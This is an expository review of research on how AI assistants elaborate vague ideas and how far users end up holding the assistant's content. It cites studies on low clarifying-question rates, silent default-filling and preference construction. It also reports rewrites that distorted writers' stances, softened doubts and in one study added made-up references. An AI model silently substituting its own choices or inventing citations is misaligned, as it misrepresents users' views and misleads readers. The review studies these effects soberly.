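# When an AI Assistant Elaborates a Vague Idea: Whose Idea the User Ends Up Holding

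## What an assistant does with a vague idea

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests made in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People give assistants well-defined jobs, such as translating a letter, but also ideas they have barely begun to work out. The assistant can turn a hunch about a business into a business plan, or a complaint about the council into an open letter. The person often approves of the result and may go on to defend it or act on it. Whether the idea is still theirs depends on what the question means, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

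The *seed idea* is what the user had in mind and expressed before seeing any text from the assistant. The *elaboration* is the assistant's fuller version of it. *Added content* is any claim or choice in the elaboration that the seed idea neither states nor implies.

### The empty shops

Suppose a resident tells an assistant, "Our town should do something about its empty shops." The assistant replies with a one-page plan that makes ten claims.

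1. The empty shops are a problem for the town.
2. The town should act, and should not simply wait for the shops to fill.
3. The council should persuade owners to offer short leases of six months.
4. The council should give grants to local founders.
5. Independent shops should have priority over chains.
6. Work should begin on the high street.
7. Local artists should have the use of the windows until a tenant arrives.
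8. The council should hire a part-time officer to match owners with tenants.
9. Half of the empty shops should have tenants within two years.
10. Owners should pay a tax on property that stands vacant for more than a year.

Claims 1 and 2 restate the seed idea or follow from it. Claims 3 to 9 settle questions it left open. Claim 10 conflicts with the resident's unstated view that owners who cannot find a tenant should not have to pay extra for their bad luck. The resident reads the plan and says, "yes, that's what I meant."

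The example is invented, and tidier than real exchanges are. By a simple count, eight of the ten claims are added content.

### How the gaps get filled

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product:

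P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The resident's opinion of property taxes isn't in this expression because the resident never typed it. (It could be included if the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations and adds them to *x*.) But the model has learned from many texts in which plans for town centres come with leases, grants and taxes. Once it has written "the council should offer", some offer has to follow, and a common one is more likely than a rare one.

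The reply could also leave the matter open. A person drafting the same plan might write "length of lease: to be decided", or ask. Assistants seldom ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information in stages, so that a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications became "Help me work on this article". They then recorded whether a model's first reply was a question or an answer. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent. Four models with downloadable weights asked between 1.2 and 3.6 percent of the time. Larger models had no consistent advantage, so the researchers blame training rather than a lack of ability. After a model has learned to continue text, companies train it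 further on example conversations and on scores for good replies, and most of that training rewards answering at once.

A low rate of asking does not prove that assistants guessed without saying so, because a response that opens with "I'm assuming you mean the high street" still counts as an answer. The test also bears less directly on drafting than on advice and information, since requests to create something or carry out a task make up only about 6 percent of the collection.

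Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models can recognize ambiguous questions. Asked to judge, most of the ten older models they tested labelled ambiguous questions correctly, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. Those figures overstate the models' ability to recognize ambiguity, since many also called clear questions ambiguous. When given the same questions to answer, the models nearly always just answered. Zhang and colleagues found something similar. When they added an instruction encouraging questions, Qwen3.5-27B went from asking on 1.6 percent of requests with an unclear goal to asking on 38.4 percent, but it also asked on 42.8 percent of requests that were already complete. The instruction seems to have made the model more willing to ask without giving it much sense of when to, though Zhang and colleagues take the rise as proof of a suppressed ability.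 It became much better at choosing when to ask after further training that rewarded useful questions, asking on 88.4 percent of the unclear requests and 5.2 percent of the complete ones.

Assistants tend to fill gaps by default, but an instruction can change this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small test in which models answered questions that their reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 percent. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material lowered these rates to zero and 6 percent. The gaps in that test were missing facts, though, which are easier to define than wishes a user hasn't stated.

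Developers want some of this guessing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, says a model should usually "take a stab" at a vague request and mention what further information would improve the answer, unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the task is too unclear. In one example, a user asks for help with a Valentine's card to a husband. The approved reply asks about tone and shared memories, while a ready-made card full of generic devotion counts as a violation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell and Carlsmith want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally" and warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Under either document, the plan for the shops could be a reasonable first reply if the assistant marked its guesses as guesses.

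There is also a decent argument that asking would not have helped. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who find out what they want during a conversation. Someone who knows they want a pet in the story but has not thought of a cat cannot answer "what type of pet?" A resident who has never thought about leases may have nothing to say about their length, but a concrete proposal at least gives them something to react to.

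Users leave details out of a prompt for different reasons, and the prompt does not show the model which reason applies. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, separate three cases. A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user, as might be true of the artists in the windows. It is *underexpressed* if the user has a definite answer but has not conveyed it, as with the resident's position on the tax. It is *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others, as could be true of the choice between chains and independents. A default does no harm in the underconstrained case, misrepresents the user in the underexpressed case, and helps to form the preference it was supposed to serve in the indeterminate case. Ram and colleagues add that a system can shape what the user is taken to want without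 seeming to take any initiative, "as when it silently fills in a default".

The guesses are also unstable. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) checked 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often meet requirements nobody stated, but inconsistently. Performance on these unstated requirements is also more likely to degrade after a model update than performance on stated ones. The same line about empty shops might produce a different set of seven choices next month. An early guess can also persist after a correction. One failure that *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) tests for is a plan that keeps an earlier budget or scheduling assumption after the user has clarified it.

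### Three forms of help

The research on all this uses assistants that do rather different jobs, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another.

*Inline autocomplete* suggests the next few words or the next sentence while the person is typing. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool in which a suggestion appeared at the cursor after a pause of about two seconds and vanished when typing resumed. Writers could accept, edit or ignore it. The resident would type "our town should do something about its empty shops", stop to think, and find "such as offering short leases" already on the screen. The tool adds content in small pieces, each of which the person can refuse, and does so when the person would otherwise be working out what to say.

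*Rewriting* starts from a draft, so the person has already committed to some reasons and an order for them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people in the UK write paragraphs of at least 100 words on political proposals, then told a model to "rewrite" or "improve" some of the paragraphs without changing the length. A faithful rewrite would add no content. Askell and Carlsmith use almost the same case as an example of reading a request too liberally, where someone wants an essay to flow better and the assistant makes substantive edits.

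*Expanding* starts from notes or a single line, as it did for the resident. Röttger and colleagues also tested two versions of expanding. In one, the model wrote a paragraph from the person's bullet points. In the other, it had only a number between 0 and 100 showing how far the person agreed with the proposal, so every reason had to come from the model. The less the writer supplied, the more the model's text changed how readers saw the writer, though rewriting a full paragraph also had an effect.

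Every participant in that experiment had written out their own opinion before seeing the model's version, whichever input the model received, so they had something to compare it with. In the shops example, the resident has only one line to compare with the model's version.

### Five questions in one

The question "Whose idea is it?" combines at least five questions, and the resident's reply, "yes, that's what I meant," does not by itself answer any of them.

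The easiest question to answer is who supplied the *content*. Comparing the resident's line with the plan mostly settles it, and the count of eight in ten came from that comparison. Few people keep such a count. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers describing interactive AI systems and found that the systems seldom trace a jointly made intention back to what each side contributed. Comparing the texts also can't show that claim 10 contradicts the resident's view, because that view appears in neither text.

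The resident may have noticed the tax, disliked it and let it pass, or may not have noticed it at all. Psychologists use *choice blindness* for accepting an outcome one did not choose, and often giving reasons for it, without reporting the mismatch. *Covert detection* is noticing such a mismatch and not reporting it. An observer sees the same behavior in both cases, and the difference matters because people often approve what a model writes. When Röttger and colleagues told people to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23 percent of the time. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), where a model refined people's ideas for them, 90 percent of participants in a coded sample of 20 conversations simply accepted the refinement, some no doubt because it was good.

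*Belief* is a separate question, because a person can approve a document without believing what it says. Researchers usually measure *attitude shift*, the difference in stated views between people who used an assistant and comparable people who did not. To make a shift easier to detect, they often use an *opinionated assistant*, which is set up to favour one side of an issue. If the resident comes to support the vacancy tax, that is *replacement*, meaning that the user ends up with the assistant's content in place of something they already held or would have reached without it. It is less clear whether six-month leases replaced anything, because the resident may have had no view on leases.

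*Credit* concerns memory. Suppose that weeks later, at a public meeting, the resident says, "I've always thought we should give grants to local founders." That would be *source misattribution*, remembering an idea or a text but crediting it to the wrong source.

The last issue is *ownership*, which depends partly on which standard we apply. Here we use *informed endorsement*, which means that the user keeps an idea after learning which parts the assistant supplied and what the alternatives were. The resident could meet this standard for the leases and fail it for the tax.

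In practice, the answers can differ. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, showing each a replay of the session to jog their memory. One participant agreed with points that they "hadn't actually thought of" while writing, so the content came from the assistant but the agreement was the writer's own. Another noticed that the text had "deviated from my original neutral stance" and was fine with that. Two others disliked the assistant's suggestions and argued against them, so their sentences and opinions were their own, but the assistant had chosen the subject. The interviews show that these combinations occur, but 19 are too few to establish how common each one is.

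A user can credit the assistant accurately and still have had their belief changed by it, which is the most awkward of these cases for anyone who hopes that clear labels will solve the problem. One of the interviewed writers said that "the suggestion kinda convinced me that the cons are more", naming both the source and the effect. The resident could likewise tell a neighbour, correctly, that the vacancy tax was the assistant's idea, and then argue for it. The neighbour still couldn't tell from this whether the resident had weighed the tax against the old objection or had never considered the two together.

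## Whether a vague idea is definite enough to be replaced

The resident's line about the empty shops did not mention leases, grants or artists. It is natural to object that the assistant can't have replaced the resident's ideas on these points if the resident had none. The objection covers most of the plan. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An assistant replaces a person's idea on some point only if the person already had a definite idea on that point.
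2. A person who brings a vague idea has no definite idea on the points it leaves open.
3. The assistant's added content settles only those open points.
4. Therefore the added content replaces nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Which premise is weakest depends on why the idea is vague. The person may have a definite view but have expressed it badly, they may have a partial plan with some details left open on purpose, or they may have no view yet on the point.

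Ram and colleagues call a badly expressed view "underexpressed", and their term "indeterminate" is close to describing a missing view. They call a detail "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice will do. A detail left open on purpose is different, because people often postpone the decisions they care about most. One vague sentence can contain all these kinds of gaps.

### A definite view, badly expressed

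In his early nineteenth-century essay *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts While Speaking* (published in English by Pastelegram), the German writer Heinrich von Kleist describes people who sit quietly through a lively conversation, suddenly burst out with something incomprehensible, and then look embarrassed. Kleist thought it likely that these people had a clear and apt thought but lost it when they went from thinking to speaking.

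Premise 2 is false of such people, because they are describing a definite idea in vague words. It is also false of the resident's view on the vacancy tax, which the resident never tried to put into words.

We can test whether someone has a definite view by asking about the point in more than one way before they see any text from the assistant. Someone who really thinks that unlucky owners shouldn't pay extra should reject the tax whether they are choosing between two policies, rating each one separately or listing what they would object to in a plan. Asking afterwards is a much weaker test, because a person who says "Yes, that's what I meant" may have got the view from the text.

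### A plan with details left open

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that intentions for the future usually belong to incomplete plans. People settle some things in advance because they can't deliberate about everything at the moment of acting, and because they need to coordinate their own activities and coordinate with others. They fill in the rest as the time approaches.

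Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan doesn't include a way of getting to the airport, so he will have to choose one. His other plans limit his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he can weigh speed and convenience against cost. Bratman calls this limiting role a "filter of admissibility". So some ways of filling a gap in a plan are wrong even before the planner has chosen how to fill it.

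This is a problem for premise 3. Suppose the resident has agreed with some neighbours that the scheme must not require new council staff, but has not thought about how owners and tenants would find each other. The assistant's proposal to use a part-time officer answers that question but breaks the agreement. If the resident adopts the plan without noticing the conflict, the assistant has replaced something the resident had already decided.

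A partial plan is definite enough to be replaced if the person can say, before seeing any options, that a question is still open and what would rule out an answer. A resident who says "I haven't decided who would do the matching, but it can't be a new employee" meets this test.

Filling a gap too early also has drawbacks. Bratman holds that a plan needs only as much detail as the planner believes is necessary for now. The resident doesn't need to fix the length of a lease until an owner is willing to discuss one, and by then may know what owners will accept. Bratman also points out that people normally don't reconsider their intentions, and that they adjust their other plans to fit them. It can therefore be reasonable to keep a choice one wouldn't make afresh, because reconsidering it would be more trouble than it was worth. Bratman was writing about ordinary human planning, but his reasoning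 doesn't depend on who first proposed the detail. If the resident accepts six-month leases today and local founders budget around them, the leases will be hard to undo next spring.

The objection does hold for some gaps that people leave on purpose. People leave details open partly so that someone else can deal with them, and a resident who wanted the assistant to pick any workable lease loses nothing when it does.

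### No view yet

*The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews a line of experiments begun in the late 1960s. They suggest that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar choices often form a preference only when somebody asks for it, and that how they are asked affects the preference they form. Economists, by contrast, have traditionally assumed that a person already has a complete ranking of the options and picks the highest.

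An early demonstration used gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of winning a modest amount, and a long shot, with a lower chance of winning a large amount. The two had the same or nearly the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. For one pair the sums were:

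Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet they had picked. Over the six pairs that the researchers analysed, the answers came out like this:

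| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later asked a higher price for the long shot about five times in six. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every safe bet they had chosen. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little. A choice between two bets has no obvious starting point, so people give more weight to the chances of winning.

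Carelessness can't account for these figures. Suppose that each answer came from one true preference, which favoured the safe bet with probability *p*, and that students sometimes slipped, independently, when choosing or when pricing. Call the four proportions in the table *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the rows. Then

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*))

The right-hand side comes to about 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, so no single true preference with random slips fits the data.

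The students were about as confident when their answers were inconsistent as when they were consistent. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their preference for a safe bet at 3.10 on average when their prices later contradicted it, and at 3.06 when their prices agreed. So a strong feeling of "that's what I meant" is poor evidence that someone already held the view.

In a smaller version of the experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money after several chances to revise their answers, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. The experimenters then tried to talk these 11 out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only when they saw how someone could exploit the inconsistency to keep taking their points, and two refused to change anything. One participant explained that a bet's worth had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something", and a resident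 who receives one finished plan has nothing to compare it with either.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons. Slovic also describes a road safety result that is closer to the resident's problem. When researchers asked people to choose between two programmes, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two seemed equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

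These people may still have had something in mind. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were quite consistent within a single task, and 70 percent never asked more for a safe bet than for the long shot paired with it. Reversals also disappeared in two sets of market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may just have learned to give matching answers. I don't think we can tell which from the experiments.

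But they do supply a test. If a person's answer changes with the form of the question, and the person has learned nothing new in between, then the person has no settled view on that comparison and Premise 2 is true.

An assistant's job is riskier when the user has no earlier view. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose argument Slovic summarizes, came close to this conclusion about doctors. Doctors are now supposed to respect patients by informing them and letting them decide. MacLean argued that if patients form their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor can't claim to have had no influence. The doctor is helping to construct the preference and has to do this consciously, without dominating the patient.

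### Finding a view by speaking or writing

People can also arrive at a view without anyone suggesting one. In the essay that describes the tongue-tied guests, Kleist mainly advises talking a problem over with the next acquaintance you meet, even one who knows nothing about it. When he was stuck on a legal question or a piece of algebra, he would explain it to his sister, who sat behind him working. She knew no law, had never studied mathematics, and didn't steer him with clever questions. But he had "some kind of obscure inkling" of the answer, and once he had begun a sentence his mind had to find an ending for it. It helped most if she moved as though to interrupt. She gave him an audience and some pressure but none of the content, whereas an assistant would have finished the sentence for him.

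Linda Flower and John Hayes gave a more systematic account of writing in the early 1980s. According to Thomson's summary in *the process of writing* (2026), writers plan, put their ideas into words and review the result, and they can do any of these in the middle of another. A writer may change the plan halfway through a sentence. Flower and Hayes thought that skilled writers make discoveries because they keep adapting what they have to say to their purpose and readers, which changes how they see the subject. If they are right, an assistant that puts a writer's ideas into words also removes many of the occasions when the writer would have changed the plan.

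Researchers had long assumed that writing leads to discovery, but had not tested how. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) tested this in *Discovery Through Writing* with 78 Dutch students, who wrote an article on whether growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good thing. They all first spent ten minutes listing ideas. Half then spent five minutes summing up their opinion in one sentence, while the other half made a structured outline. They had 30 minutes to write, and software recorded their keystrokes. Before and after writing, they rated how much they felt they knew about the topic from 1 to 7.

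Among the students who began from one sentence, understanding grew most for those who wrote spontaneously, with short pauses and frequent revision in mid-sentence. Students who began from an outline generally gained little understanding, and for them spontaneous writing was associated with a decline. Students who reorganized their text more as they wrote also tended to report greater gains. Overall, better articles were not associated with larger gains in understanding, so a polished plan for the shops would not be evidence that the resident had worked anything out.

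The resident's line resembles the one-sentence opinion, and the assistant's reply provides an outline and more. The experiment suggests that the resident might have learned something by continuing to write from that line alone, and studies of co-writing offer some evidence that suggestions interrupt a writer's own search for ideas. But the experiment relied on a single self-rating, and students could feel better informed without reaching a different opinion. Baaijen and Galbraith also did not assign anyone to write spontaneously, so some other difference between the students could explain part of the result.

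### The view the user would have reached

If people can find a view by writing, premise 1 is too narrow, because it counts only ideas that a person already has. Somebody who fills in an undecided voter's ballot takes a decision away from the voter, even though the voter had no preference to override. The resident is better placed than the voter because the resident can read the plan and refuse it. But the resident might have reached a different view without the assistant, and the plan can replace that view as well as one the resident already holds.

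Suppose the resident had no opinion about chains and independents, and favours independents after reading the plan. To test whether the assistant replaced a view the resident would have formed later, a researcher has to say what would have happened without the assistant. The resident might have written a plan alone, talked to a shopkeeper or asked a different assistant, and each could have led to a different view. The researcher also has to set a date by which the view should have formed and decide how to ask about it, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's students gave conflicting answers to two forms of what was meant to be the same question. The test needs a comparison group, with people assigned at random to use the assistant or not.

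An experiment like this compares groups. Suppose 50 percent of the people who used the assistant end up favouring independents, against 30 percent of those who did not. In a large enough experiment, this would mean that the assistant changed the views of at least 20 percent of its users. It could have changed the views of as many as 80 percent, by winning over 50 percent and putting off the 30 percent who would otherwise have favoured independents. The totals don't show where in this range the true figure lies or which users changed their views. Equal totals in the two groups wouldn't rule out an effect either.

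For a single user, the obvious remedy is to record their view before they see any text, which works if they already have one. Otherwise, they may form a view by writing it down, and the record will show what they think after an exercise they might never have done.

Some claims about what a person would have thought are easier to settle. Bratman asks whether a planner who reconsidered an intention would abandon it, given new beliefs but the same underlying desires. That question often has an answer, and the planner can find it by reconsidering. The resident's question about chains may also have an answer. If the resident cares most about filling the shops quickly, and chains are the only businesses ready to sign, a little reflection would probably have led them to chains.

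In other cases nothing about the person settles what they would have thought without influence. A student might pick the safe bet when choosing between two bets but value the long shot more when pricing them. There is no answer to which bet that student would have preferred without any influence, because each way of asking is an influence. Accidents can matter as much as questions. Kleist tells how Mirabeau, in the French assembly of 1789, began a reply to the king's messenger without knowing how it would end and finished by defying the king. Kleist adds that a twitch of the messenger's upper lip may have prompted the defiance. If the resident's view of chains would have depended on which neighbour happened to call that evening, the assistant replaced no particular view, though it may have made one view much more likely than the others. If the resident would never have thought about chains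 at all, the objection is right on that point, since there was no present or future view for the assistant to replace.

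## What the model adds and how far the meaning moves

Nobody can compare the assistant's plan with the one the resident would have written alone. Röttger and colleagues could make that kind of comparison because their participants wrote their own paragraphs first. They asked strangers for their impressions of each writer based on the two versions.

### How much of the text is the model's

Autocomplete can supply half of a text even when the writer rejects most of the suggestions. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write at least 50 words each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email requesting leave. GPT-4o offered suggestions to 65 of them as they typed. These participants accepted about one suggestion in eight,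 but each suggestion could be up to ten words long. In their texts, the model supplied an average of 53 percent of the characters for Indians and 42 percent for Americans.

When the model writes a whole paragraph, writers keep nearly all of its words. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, writers edited the model's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and their changes were mostly small. The median similarity between the edited paragraph and the original was 0.96, where 1 means the two texts are identical.

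A rewrite can replace every word and keep every claim, or keep the style and add claims, so counting new words doesn't measure how much of the content is new. *CLEAR* (2025) includes a small manual check of arguments that Llama 3.1 had "improved". Where the original cited references, the model added ones it had made up.

### One writer, two versions

In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each received three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced its own version from one of these three inputs. After any edits, the participants chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone.

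Writers preferred the model's version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases and their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They probably didn't choose the model's version to save effort, because they had already written their own paragraph. In 52 percent of the cases where they preferred the model's version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Then 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. Each reader answered 29 questions about ten paragraphs, covering the opinion, the quality of the writing and the kind of person who wrote it. Röttger and colleagues kept the writers' edits and left out the cases where the writer preferred their own version, since in real life that writer would not have used the model's. These are some of the average differences on the 0–100 scales:

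| How the writer or the text came across | Change with the model's version |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were more educated and richer. The writers welcomed some changes, averaging 81 out of 100 when asked how far they would be okay with an assistant making their writing seem clearer, but they averaged 35 for making their politics seem more extreme.

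The models raised apparent confidence by 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant, but by fewer than 3 for writers who already sounded very sure. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since a paragraph that scored low partly by chance would tend to have a higher-scoring model version anyway. But chance would not explain why confidence ratings were less spread out overall for the models' paragraphs, and the same narrowing appeared on 22 of the 29 questions. The three models had nearly the same average effect, so switching assistants would probably not have helped.

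Two follow-up experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 people played a trust game for real money. For each paragraph, they had 20 pence and could give any part of it to the writer, on the understanding that the gift would triple and the writer could return some. In the second, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Both experiments used paragraphs the models had written from bullet points. Half came from the pairs whose two versions had made the most different impressions, and half from the pairs whose versions had made the most similar ones.

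| Advantage of the model's version | All pairs | Similar impressions | Very different impressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra pence given to the writer | +1.56 | +0.58 | +2.49 |
| Extra movement towards the paragraph's stance (0–100) | +1.41 | No significant difference | +2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself makes people trust and agree with the text. That may be right, but they selected the distorted pairs rather than creating them at random. Since the models changed weak writing most, those pairs probably contain weaker human paragraphs, which are easier to improve on. Either way, a well-written plan might win the neighbours over to the vacancy tax, which the resident would have opposed if asked.

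### Less input, more distortion

The average change across the 20 questions with a 0–100 scale depended heavily on what the model had to work from:

| What the model received | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The writer's paragraph, with an instruction to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |
| The writer's paragraph, with an instruction to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| The writer's bullet points | 10.2 |
| Only the 0–100 agreement rating | 10.5 |

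Distortion fell most when the model had a paragraph from the writer instead of bullet points. A model that had the writer's reasons as bullet points distorted impressions almost as much as one that had only a single number. A list of reasons leaves out how sure the writer is, what annoys them about the subject and what they would concede to the other side. Even a clumsy paragraph contains at least some of that.

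These averages count changes in either direction, whether or not the writer would have liked them, so they include the large gains in clarity and information. A score of 10 doesn't mean that the model got the person's opinion twice as wrong as a score of 5. The order was also slightly different for apparent extremity, where the effect was largest for bullet points, probably because a rating of 62 shows how strongly someone agrees, whereas two reasons in favour show only which side they are on. In a later experiment that used only bullet points, the unmodified models made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

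Vague ideas usually have the same gap. "Our town should do something about its empty shops" gives a direction but no strength or reasons, and it could come from someone who is mildly irritated or from someone ready to stand for the council. The resident's line is therefore closer to the bottom of the table than to the top, and it is reasonable to expect about as much distortion as the bullet points and ratings produced. There is little sign that the distortion would be much worse, because also removing the reasons added only 0.3 points.

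This comparison with the experiment applies to the vacancy tax, on which the resident had a definite but unstated view. The resident may have had no view on chains and independents, in which case there was no view for the plan to distort.

### Where revisions go

A person who writes a full draft and asks only for a revision gives the model much more to preserve. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared models' revisions with the writers' own. The study used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

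The researchers measured how far the meaning had moved by turning each essay into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the directions in which these lists varied most. They kept two, which gave each essay a position on a flat map, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrow's length and angle show how far and in which direction the essay moved.

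All three models' arrows were long and nearly parallel and ended in an area where no student's essay lay, while the students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' revisions had 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns and many more adjectives. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples where doubts about self-driving cars became milder or disappeared. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a similar drift in personal stories. Models expanded contractions and replaced informal phrases with standard prose, whether they were told to "improve" the text or only to "rewrite" it.

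Abdulhai and colleagues stress that large shifts remained even under a prompt they label "minimal", but that prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows it to change every sentence. The prompt moved essays almost as far as a request to expand them. On one of the two embeddings they used, GPT-5 mini's average shift was 0.29 under the "minimal" prompt and 0.38 when expanding, and Claude moved essays slightly further under "minimal" than when expanding. A request to revise the grammar is a better test of light editing, and there GPT-5 mini's shift was only about 0.05. So the experiment shows that "rewrite" is a much bigger request than a user might think, not that models ignore a request for minimal edits.

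A small average shift in meaning can hide a serious error. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's grammar revision changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready. The reason now contradicts the conclusion, and "perhaps" is gone. These changes would barely affect an embedding of the whole essay, but the student should notice them.

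The long arrows also need careful interpretation. A flat map leaves out much of the variation between texts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of claims that models all give the same answers, the first two directions captured only 25 to 41 percent of it. Embeddings also reflect things other than meaning. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and found that, with one commonly used network, the longer versions had more similar embeddings. Other networks were more or less sensitive to length, and Liu and Shu did not test the ones that Abdulhai and colleagues used. Part of the shift in the expanded essays could therefore be due to their length. Length is a much weaker explanation for the shift in the "minimal"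 revisions, which were supposed to stay about as long as the drafts. Changes of style could still account for some of the movement, because an embedding doesn't separate changes in wording from changes in what a text claims.

### More extreme or more neutral?

An experiment in the same paper seems to contradict the finding that models make people sound more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Neutral essays were 69 percent more common among people who had the model write much of the text than among people who had no model. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

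The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and their essays would then have been more neutral even without it. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without it, but this too may reflect who chose to use the model that way.

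A larger comparison suggests that the model does contribute to the neutrality. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by invited writers in 195 *New York Times* debates with answers to the same questions from five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions with two clear sides, 76 percent of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63 percent of the models' essays. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically answered that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility.

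The difference may depend on whether the model's input shows which side the user is on. The models in Röttger and colleagues' experiment were always given the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, and they argued the writer's side more firmly than the writer had. Kim and colleagues' models were given only a question, and they hedged. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments varied only that factor. If it is right, an assistant would argue for acting on the empty shops more firmly than the resident does, and would be cautious about whatever the resident left open.

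### Different users, similar plans

If many people bring different vague ideas to the same few models, their finished texts may become more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes experiments from before 2025 that found this effect. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, although each person felt more productive.

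People writing with a model's suggestions can choose the subject and still end up with a more generic version of it. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most people ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi and none writing alone did, but that is too few to prove a change of preference. The suggestions had a clearer effect on how people wrote. For example, Indians writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

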